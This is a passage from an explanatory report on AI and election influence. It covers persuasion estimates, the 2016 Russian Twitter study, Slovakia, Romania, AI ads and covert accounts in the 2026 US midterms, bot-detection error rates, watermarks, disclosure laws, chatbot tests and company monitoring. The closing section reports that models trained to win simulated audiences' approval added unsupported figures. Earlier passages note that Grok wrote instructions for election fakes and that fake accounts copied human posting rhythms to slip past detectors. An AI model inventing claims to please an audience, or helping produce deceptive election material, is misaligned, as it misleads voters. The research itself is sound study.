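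Each voter also talked to only one side's chatbot, and nobody contradicted it before the researchers asked for the voter's final opinion. In a real campaign, voters would hear from rivals, journalists and friends, and both parties could use chatbots. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments suggest that a quick correction can undo much of the persuasion. Friends may also be more persuasive than strangers, but all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers. A long-standing AI persona could gain some of a friend's advantage, but the experiments didn't measure how much.

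Apart from an undisclosed experiment on the forum Reddit, researchers have mostly had to estimate what would happen outside a survey. The basic calculation is:

*extra votes = people contacted × share who hold a full conversation × change in vote choice × share of the effect that lasts*

In the example below, an operation contacts a million American voters a month before an election. The example uses the American vote-choice result for Harris, and the other figures are assumptions.

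| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voters contacted | 1,000,000 | Assumption |
| Share who hold a full conversation | 2% | Assumption; it could be far lower |
| Conversations | 20,000 | Calculated |
| Change in vote choice | 2.13 percentage points | The rise in stated support for Harris after the pro-Harris conversation |
| Extra votes immediately | 426 | Calculated |
| Share of the effect left on election day | One third | Assumes that vote choice fades like the overall effect in the US study |
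| Extra votes on election day | 142 | Calculated |

The calculation also assumes that people vote as they say they will, that unpaid strangers are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that no opponent replies. If all 142 voters switched from the rival candidate, the margin would change by 284 votes. With the largest Canadian effect, 7.2 points, the operation would gain 480 votes instead of 142.

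An effect that looks impressive in a survey can become very small in a population, as the sceptics expect. But the share of voters who take part matters as much as persuasiveness, and it is the least certain number in the table. If 20 per cent of voters held a full conversation, the gain would be 1,420 votes. To reach that many people, an operator would need accounts they already talk to or a chatbot they already consult, because better arguments would not bring them into the conversation.

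## Whether operations have changed elections

Researchers cannot rerun an election without the propaganda, so they lack the control group they would have in a persuasion experiment. They have to infer an operation's effect from what voters saw and how they later voted, and the evidence is rarely good enough to settle the question.

### Why the question is hard

Exposure to propaganda does not prove that it changed anyone's vote. People can scroll past a post that appears in their feed, and those who see the most propaganda often agree with it already. In a close race, the economy, a poor debate or a fake video could each account for a one-point loss, and the result alone does not show which did.

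An effect large enough to decide a close race can still be too small for a survey to detect. A poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a one-point shift. But in a landslide, an operation could win over thousands of voters without changing who takes office.

The platforms hold the best evidence, because they know which users saw which posts. Ahmed, the communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that it was "problematic" for researchers to depend on social media companies to share such data. Falsehoods in private messaging apps are even harder to track.

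### The 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter

Researchers had unusually good data on the Internet Research Agency's campaign in the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users by the polling company YouGov, which questioned them in April 2016 and at the end of October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and used lists published by Twitter to identify posts from Russian accounts.

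This method measures which posts could have appeared in a person's feed, not which ones the person read. About 63 per cent of respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which would mean roughly 32 million Americans. But 1 per cent of respondents, only about fifteen people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures. Strong Republicans, most of whom probably favoured Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

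Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their minds more. They found no meaningful relationship between the number of posts and people's opinions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes.

The size of effect the study can rule out varies by outcome. For all but one of the opinion measures, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely people's answers vary). That is a loose limit, since a field experiment they cite put the effect of televised issue advertisements at about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian posts could have had several times the effect of those advertisements without the researchers detecting it.

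The estimate for votes is more precise. Exposure was associated with a 0.18-percentage-point fall in voting for Trump, with a margin of error from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin, which they call his closest, although he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. A voter who switches sides also changes the margin by two votes, so a 0.78-point effect across the whole electorate could have decided the election.

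However, only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. If the campaign there affected only those users, and they voted at about the same rate as other people, an effect at the top of the range would have moved the national margin by about 0.33 points. A shift of that size could have changed the result in Michigan but not in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Trump would still have won. The study is therefore good evidence that the Twitter campaign alone did not decide the election, although it does not rule out a small effect.

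The study by Eady and colleagues is also observational, so people who had many Russian posts in their feeds may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. It does not cover Facebook, Instagram or the leaked Democratic Party emails. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so make them doubt the election.

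### Slovakia and Romania

People who believe that AI or automation has already changed an election usually cite Slovakia or Romania. Both cases involved manipulation, but nobody has measured its effect on votes.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. It appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about five points.

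Some commentators concluded that Šimečka lost the election because of the recording, partly because late polls had shown a close race. But exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted, put his party narrowly ahead. Those polls should already have counted any voters the recording persuaded, yet they were wrong by about as much as the recording supposedly changed the result. The case shows that someone could release a convincing fake when it was hard to answer, but it does not show who made the recording or whether it changed the result.

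The disputed methods in Romania's 2024 presidential election were mainly paid promotion and coordinated accounts. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single digits for most of the campaign, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Romania's president then released intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts becoming very active shortly before the vote. The documents also described payments of about $381,000 from one TikTok user to others who promoted Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

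The documents compared the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere but contained no proof that Russia had directed it. Investigative journalists then complicated the question of who paid by reporting that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had funded an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The court's ruling mentioned AI as well as undeclared funding, but the published evidence was mostly about accounts and payments and did not establish that generative AI had made much difference.

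The annulment is not evidence that the campaign changed the outcome, because a court can decide that a contest was unfair without calculating how many votes were affected. Georgescu's sudden rise makes it plausible that TikTok helped him, perhaps a great deal, but he also appealed to voters who were angry with the established parties. When Romania reran the election in May 2025 without him, another far-right candidate, George Simion, won about 41 per cent in the first round before losing the run-off. Many Romanians were evidently willing to vote for such a candidate, whatever effect the TikTok accounts had on the first vote.

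### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterms of 3 November 2026 were a larger test, because campaigns and foreign operators had far better AI tools than in 2024. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reported that tens of millions of people voted without widespread disruption. The Republicans lost both the House and the Senate.

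Most of the political AI content that researchers counted came from American campaigns and groups supporting them. Their advertisements name a sponsor, so they are not covert operations, even when they show candidates doing things they never did. The Wesleyan Media Project found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI labels and having staff look for AI images. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the counts for May and September. The October figures come from NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

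| Date of count | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share of advertisements | Republican share of spending | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | – | – | – |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |
| Last weekend before the election | Close to 300 | Over $187 million | – | Over 90% | – |

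"Republican" here includes outside groups that supported the party's candidates. The last spending figure comes from NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR report from late November. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the Republican share of the advertisements themselves at 90 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the October count, because it would require about 90 new Republican advertisements when the total had risen by only about 80.

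The totals are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, not what they spent on AI. An advertisement counts in full whether AI invented a candidate's speech or only improved the background. The Wesleyan researchers describe both types in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). They also think they have missed many advertisements, since AI is often hard to spot.

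The $187 million paid for a small part of what voters saw. The two sides spent $463 million on advertising in Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October alone, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026).

Labels were uncommon, and the counts probably overstate their share because the researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for labels. State laws seem to have made little difference. Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of the AI advertisements carried a label in states with rules on AI in campaigns, and 32 per cent in states without them. Some of these advertisements were exempt or may have aired before a law took effect, so the comparison does not measure how many sponsors broke the rules.

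Many of the candidates supported by the advertisements lost. In Michigan, Mike Rogers lost a Senate race to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed after Rogers's campaign showed El-Sayed plotting inside a Trojan horse and an outside group showed him laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, Ken Paxton lost to James Talarico after Paxton's campaign and its supporters made several deepfakes of Talarico, who ended his own advertisements with the words "Made by humans, not A.I." Bruce Blakeman lost the race for governor of New York after using AI against the incumbent, Kathy Hochul. But Paxton had earlier won the Republican primary, in which an advertisement supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman.

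These results provide little evidence about whether the advertisements worked. Republicans paid for most of them in a year when many polls predicted a Democratic victory, so their candidates would probably have lost often even without the advertisements. Paxton could have lost whether an advertisement gained him a point, cost him a point or had no effect.

Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NPR that the advertisements may have failed because they were often absurd. One voter in Texas remembered thinking they were "so clearly fake" but could not recall any details. However, Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warned that viewers may recognise that a video is AI-generated and still accept its claim about a candidate, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026)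 reports that researchers at New York University thought such advertisements would probably be better at mobilising supporters or raising money than at changing voters' choices. The amount of money they raised could not be measured from election results.

AI may matter more for what campaigns can afford. One maker of campaign advertisements said a scene that once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK. Cheaper production could help candidates with little money, but in 2026 the side that spent more on Senate advertising for much of the autumn also used AI more.

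### Covert operations in the midterms

Counts of fake accounts can suggest that an operation has a larger audience than it does. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X from 31 August to 19 October. Its analysis covered six races in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio. About one in nine posts on each race showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. Cyabra classed about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated. One account in Kansas, created no earlier than April, had posted nearly 11,000 times.

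Yet real users drew 99.8 per cent of the views on X. If one in nine posts on X was inauthentic, as in the sample as a whole, the average inauthentic post got about one-sixtieth as many views as the average real one. Some of that gap reflects the large audiences of famous candidates and news outlets, but the gap also fits Nimmo's argument about distribution.

The view counts do not show whether the accounts created the kind of false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues expect from AI swarms. In Georgia, fake accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the candidates for governor whom Cyabra studied, which could have misled anyone who read them. But Cyabra's count does not show that AI wrote the replies, and one of the company's vice presidents said that real people were operating some of the fake profiles.

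Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or whether they changed any votes. The accounts attacked candidates from both parties, which makes their operators' aims harder to guess. Cyabra also sells fake-account detection, and its classification relies on signs such as simultaneous posting and repeated talking points. Enthusiastic supporters who copy one another can produce some of the same signs.

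Other investigators looked for foreign operations and found that they had little reach. CNA reports that Graphika identified three groups of China-linked accounts on X that got most of their attention from within their own circles. Alethea found that Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, was targeting American, Israeli and French elections at the same time in early October. It used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to produce more than 150,000 posts on X. Most of the articles in the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines were about US-Iran relations, so the midterms were not its main subject.

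US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but that these efforts appeared minimal overall. The expected surge in foreign activity around election day did not happen, and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered ballot counts. A *New York Times* summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Tried to Undermine the Nation’s Elections. It Didn’t Work* adds that Russia-linked campaigns against Democrats gained little traction, and that the Kremlin may have been more interested in France's elections the following spring. Talarico won even though the false accusation against him spread much further.

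### Two readings of a quiet election

The simplest reading is that the threat failed. The known foreign operations struggled to find an audience, and the party that used far more AI advertising lost both chambers. Strong government defences probably don't explain this. Just before the vote, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). If operators achieved little under those conditions, their own weakness was probably part of the reason.

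The same cuts also support a more cautious reading, because fewer officials were looking for operations and sharing what they found. CNA notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units after the government reduced its own teams in 2025, but Meta and other social media companies had also cut their platform safety staff. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thinks some attempts may have gone unnoticed and others been stopped quietly. People targeted by an operation may also prefer not to say so.

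Official findings can take a long time to appear. US intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but its conclusions became public only in September 2026, when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported them, citing anonymous sources. The agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. An equally thorough account of the 2026 elections may not appear before the next presidential campaign is under way.

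A landslide is also a poor test of small effects. An operation that shifted the vote by half a point in every state could have gone unnoticed in 2026 and decided an election like that of 2016. Timing could matter as much as the margin. Ahmed is particularly concerned about false information about how to vote that spreads just before polling day, when there is little time to correct it. We can't tell from one calm election how often an operation will change the result of a closer one.

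The first reading is well supported for the covert operations that investigators found, since several teams reported small audiences. It is much weaker for the advertisements, which did reach voters. NPR's late November report still relied on election results and the opinions of strategists and voters, none of which can isolate the advertisements' effect. The second reading is right about these gaps in the evidence but, as with undetected swarms, the gaps are not evidence of hidden success.

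In a poll from the University of California, San Diego, 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 66 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats. Few of them can have known whether this had happened, and researchers did not know either. If such worries make people less willing to accept results, the midterms could have produced the indirect effect that Eady and colleagues suspected in the 2016 election, even if no operation changed any votes.

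Researchers could learn more by repeating the 2016 study, preferably on several platforms. They would need voters who agreed to share their feeds before the election, and lists of fake accounts from the platforms. Eady and colleagues could not have identified the Russian posts without the lists Twitter published after 2016.

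## Whether detection and rules can keep up

Without a list like Twitter's, investigators have to find fake accounts themselves, even when a language model writes the posts. Governments have begun to require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. Both efforts work much better against operators who use commercial AI tools and public platforms than against those who avoid them.

### Accounts, groups and prompts

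Investigators can look for signs of a propaganda operation in a single account, in a group of accounts that act too much alike, or in the requests people send to an AI company's models.

Detectors that examine one account at a time use signals such as the profile's age, its posting speed and hours, and whether it repeats itself. Language models have weakened the last signal, since every post can be new, and the fox8 bots got past detectors of this kind in 2023. The timing signals are weakening too. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Both groups now post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts go quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

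On average, 86 per cent of the accounts that the company's detection models flagged were inauthentic (precision), and the models found 83 per cent of all inauthentic accounts (recall). The study left out accounts set up to spread a single story and deep-cover accounts that post only about another country's politics. Many of the patient AI personas that Schroeder and colleagues worry about would be deep-cover accounts, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily anyone could find them.

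Detectors that compare whole groups of accounts can't rely on identical text when AI rewords each message, but they can still use records of who shares whose posts. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the operators' posts also stayed unusually similar in meaning. Real networks still leave such traces. Each year Two Six found about 15 pro-Russian accounts, with tens of thousands of followers, that wrote much of what the rest of the network spread. In 2026, 72 per cent of these accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10 per cent for all the inauthentic accounts. A network would be harder to find if every account wrote its own posts and seldom shared the others'.

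Varying the wording of comments does not hide an operator's campaign from an AI company that can read the prompts, because one request for fifty different comments reveals more than any single comment does. But the company can see only how its own models are used, and it has to distinguish a propagandist's request from those of campaign staff, satirists and students.

### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

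Because bots are usually a small minority of accounts, even an accurate detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both bots and people. It flags 950 bots, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 people, so only 16 per cent of the 5,900 flagged accounts are bots.

The table applies the same detector to groups with different numbers of bots.

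| Bots among 100,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The flags are right 95 per cent of the time only when half the accounts are bots. A test on such a sample would make the detector look far more reliable than it would be on a real platform. Two Six's precision figure has the same limitation, although the company reduced the problem by looking for accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material and combining its models with human judgement.

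False alarms also inflate estimates of how many bots exist. Anyone who simply counted the flags in the first row would report 5,900 bots, nearly six times the true number. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

*true share of bots = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

In the example, this gives (5.9% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%), or 1 per cent, which is correct. But when bots are rare, a small error about the detector can greatly distort the estimate. If the analyst thinks the false alarm rate is 5.5 per cent instead of 5, the estimate falls to about 0.45 per cent, less than half the true share.

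Rauchfleisch and Kaiser criticised published bot counts on these grounds in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020). They tested Botometer, which many academic studies had used to count Twitter bots, by collecting its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts known to be human or automated. Botometer misclassified accounts of both kinds, and its scores changed over time, so the same accounts could produce a different count a few weeks later. Counts like Cyabra's in the 2026 midterms are similarly hard to interpret without knowing how often the method flags genuine users.

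A second, independent test would make the flags much more accurate. Suppose investigators check the 5,900 flagged accounts for signs of coordination, using a method that is also right 95 per cent of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. About 900 bots and 250 people would remain flagged, so 78 per cent of the flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap, because an enthusiastic supporter who posts all day may also share the same posts as a hundred others. Even so, this improvement is why investigators prefer to combine several kinds of evidence before they accuse anyone.

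### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

Marking AI content when it is generated could spare people from having to guess its origin later, which they do badly. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das, reports that American adults recognised images from early versions of the Midjourney generator about 71 per cent of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, advised voters in 2024 to look for strange lighting or unnatural movements. In WXXI News' *Voter vigilance key as AI election misinformation gets more realistic* (2026), she warned that such signs may no longer be there.

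A visible label is the simplest mark, but viewers can overlook it. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a Republican deepfake of James Talarico with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner of the screen. People can also remove labels. OpenAI's Sora put a moving logo on its videos, and within weeks free online services offered to erase it.

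To test how much Sora's logo mattered, NewsGuard made 20 Sora videos about false claims and asked three chatbots whether the videos were real or AI-generated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports how often each chatbot failed to recognise them as AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Failures with the logo removed | Failures with the logo present |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
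| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The sample was small, but the gap between the columns is large enough to suggest that the chatbots relied mostly on the logo. Grok sometimes misread even the logo, attributing one video to "Sora News", an organisation that does not exist.

Hidden marks come in two main forms. A *watermark* is a pattern in the image or sound itself that software can detect. A *provenance record* is information attached to the file about which tool made it and who edited it. Many companies use the format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. These records are easy to lose because some ordinary ways of saving a file remove them. ChatGPT also told The Decoder's reporter that a Sora video had no record when the record was still there.

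One company's detector also may not read another company's marks. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a voting rights and democracy group at New York University, raised this problem in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). For example, Google's tool can recognise what Gemini made, but OpenAI's tool may not. A voter who finds an unfamiliar picture would have to try every company's detector.

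If no detector finds a mark, the picture could be genuine, somebody could have removed the mark, or the picture could come from a generator that never adds one. A real photograph with a false caption would pass every check, and misleading context was far more common than AI in the election misinformation of 2024. Provenance may be more useful for protecting real evidence than for catching fakes. If cameras attached a secure record to each recording, a politician caught on video would find it harder to dismiss the footage as a deepfake.

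### What the law requires

California has gone furthest among US states. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes a three-step plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display these labels prominently online. The AI Transparency Act, which carries out the first step, took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Their providers must add provenance information to images, video and audio, and offer a tool for detecting it. These duties do not apply to text, so a chatbot can mass-produce political comments without marking them. A 2025 amendment delayed the act's start and added duties for large platforms and makers of recording devices, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency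 Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025).

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

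| Jurisdiction | Main disclosure rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers mark AI output, and users disclose deepfakes and some text | In force since 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for all providers to make their content detectable |
| California | Large providers mark images, video and audio and offer a detector | In force since 2 August 2026, though legislators have considered changes |
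| New York | Senders label political messages that AI has made or altered | In force, with penalties from a fine to jail |
| United States (federal) | No general rule | A labelling bill had passed a House committee but not the full House by October 2026 |

The EU dates come from Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, and the status of the federal bill comes from MeriTalk's *Illumio CTO*. Existing federal law is much narrower. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*, it bans publishing sexual images, including AI forgeries, without the subject's consent.

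Companies were slow to comply. After the August deadline, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 providers large enough for the Californian law to apply. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every test image from its own company's generator, so journalists could not fully rely on the other five.

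A campaign with a registered sponsor has a reason to obey a labelling law, but a foreign agency that creates fake journalists does not. Rules for AI companies can still affect such an agency if it uses their products and the marks in their output survive until somebody checks them. Rules for the people who send messages mostly affect domestic advertisers, and even that effect is doubtful. In the midterms, AI advertisements were about as likely to be labelled in states with such rules as in states without them.

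### Whether AI tools refuse to make fakes and recognise them

A company can also stop its tool from making deceptive images. The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. Abdiaziz Ahmed summarises the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

The researchers first posed as people inclined to believe false claims about subjects such as rigged voting machines and noncitizen voting, and put those claims to six chatbots. All six disputed the claims, even under repeated questioning. But half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to the Brennan Center report quoted in Hendrix's interview with Norden. Claude, for instance, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots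 only when party observers are present. In a separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 per cent of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging responses to 22 per cent of them and Gemini to 18 per cent.

These claims were old, and the web is full of rebuttals to them. Gemini and Copilot did much worse with the new accusation against Talarico, which nobody had yet debunked. Norden expects most election falsehoods to repeat familiar themes, so the chatbots' knowledge should carry over to new versions. That seems likely for a story about stuffed ballot boxes, but such knowledge would not have helped with an invented crime attributed to one candidate.

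The tools were much worse at refusing to make fakes. Every tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing false content, including a government memo that reported millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive that never happened. When the researchers asked for a hundred instructions for producing such material, most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote them. Some refusals were partial. One tool made the requested scene but left out the detail that suggested fraud, and another company's tool then added it.

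In October the researchers repeated the test on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons, a safeguard OpenAI had announced in May. When a Tom's Guide reporter asked it twice for a realistic picture of ballot stuffing, it produced an illustration both times (*ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes*, 2026). Meanwhile, Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

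The researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, and some explained the picture by inventing an event or a photographer. California's law did not solve this problem. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots were not looking for the labels it requires. Norden said that Gemini was an exception and did better because it checked the file's provenance information, which it warned might not be conclusive. The other companies could presumably add the same check, which makes this one of the easier failures to fix.

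The tests measured what the tools would do for someone trying to misuse them. They did not measure how often people try, or whether the resulting pictures would fool a voter. They do show that one company's safeguard protects the public only a little when another company's tool will make the pictures it blocks.

### Who is watching

AI companies now do some of the monitoring that governments and social media platforms have cut back. In *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, Myers describes OpenAI's election centre, where more than a dozen people in San Francisco worked around the clock with a second team in Washington. Software flagged suspicious prompts, staff examined them, and the company alerted platforms if someone seemed to be preparing material for their sites. The centre opened on 29 October, five days before election day and ten days after early voting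 began in Texas. Anthropic also set up its first "war room", with analysts in three cities.

The companies also write the rules that these teams enforce. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that OpenAI prohibited mass-produced campaign content and automated distribution but let campaigns use ChatGPT for work that people direct. Anthropic prohibited automated campaign messages, personalised targeting and soliciting votes. The paper did not test how well either company enforced its policy.

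Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments. Before the 2024 elections, many signed an accord in Munich to counter deceptive AI content. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared, and that he knew of no recent reports on whether companies were keeping their promises.

In the US, the federal government has withdrawn from much of this work. *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* (Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) reports that the second Trump administration closed centres for countering foreign influence at the FBI and in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. In 2025 the administration also stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared information about threats, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *For the First Time in a Decade* (2026). A joint task force of the National Security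 Agency and Cyber Command had worked on every federal election since 2018. In April 2026, the general in charge of both agencies told a Senate committee that he did not know whether it had been set up for the midterms.

Cooperation might not resume even if the money were restored. Norden said that many local election officials would now refuse federal help, because the people they used to work with have left and they distrust the administration. States have replaced some of the lost support. But an AI company that discovers a plan to spread false voting instructions in one county now has fewer established ways to warn the officials there.

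The European Union has kept more of its public monitoring. Its diplomatic service still publishes yearly counts of foreign manipulation, and its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and report on risks to elections. These reports help researchers see trends, but they usually appear too late to help anyone respond to a fake released in the last days of a campaign.

### Who gains more from AI

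One side of the dispute thinks AI helps defenders at least as much as propagandists. Operators who use commercial chatbots reveal their plans to the companies that run them, as Dark Clark's operators did in their internal reports. Nimmo told Myers that OpenAI was trying to catch operations "before they have a chance to gain traction". Defenders can also use AI to respond faster. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written warnings about election rumours, both as articles and as chatbot conversations. Gary Barlet of Illumio told MeriTalk that AI could help voters trace a claim to its original source, but this is a prediction, and his company sells cybersecurity products.

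Two Six's results give this side some support. The inauthentic accounts it studied posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024, and the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 each for Russia and China. The typical account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Two Six suggests that operators may lack the skill to create accounts with AI agents, or that X may be protected well enough to prevent this. If X's protection is the reason, detection has limited these networks without catching every account.

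The other side replies that the most capable operators now work where they can't be observed. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer sends no prompts to OpenAI or Anthropic and can leave out any marks the law requires. Even the company that runs an encrypted messaging app generally cannot read what people send on it. The drop that Two Six found could also be misleading, because a detector is most likely to miss accounts that behave more like people.

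Using an open model hides only the writing of propaganda. The user still has to reach people, and on a public platform investigators can find the account and group signals this leaves. Private messaging hides the distribution too, but a message has to pass from one chat or group to the next, which usually requires people the members already trust. An operation that used both would be very hard to observe, but it would lose much of the speed that makes automation attractive.

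The two sides disagree most about whether the operations that investigators find are typical of the rest. Better detectors alone cannot settle this, because nobody knows how many accounts they miss outside their test samples. Leaks could help because they can include posts that a detector would miss. Leaked emails from Zhanggong's propaganda office, for example, recorded thousands of posts by government commenters. With a similar archive from a recent AI-assisted operation, researchers could count how many of the operation's accounts the platforms and AI companies had already found.

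## What AI agents have done when success depended on people's reactions

Researchers can test the argument that an AI system could itself become the propagandist by checking whether a system scored on people's reactions will sometimes make things up without being told to. The best evidence would be a case in which a system has a goal that depends on how people react, makes something up in pursuit of it, measures the reaction, and revises its next message accordingly. Researchers have built such a loop with simulated audiences, and a few AI agents have had the opportunity to create one with real people.

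### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou, at Stanford University, trained two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to write posts that would get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts", and set similar conditions for the other two tasks.

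GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one message. It saw only the messages, so it could not check a claim against the original article or biography.

El and Zou used two training methods, neither of which rewarded accuracy. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to write more like the one they kept. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each persona had thought of the two messages.

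El and Zou used GPT-4o to count falsehoods in the speeches and posts by checking each one for numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the source material. They call these claims "disinformation", although the test can't show whether a model treated a claim as false. It would flag a correct number from the model's training data and miss an invented quotation. In one of their examples, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80, which could be careless rounding.

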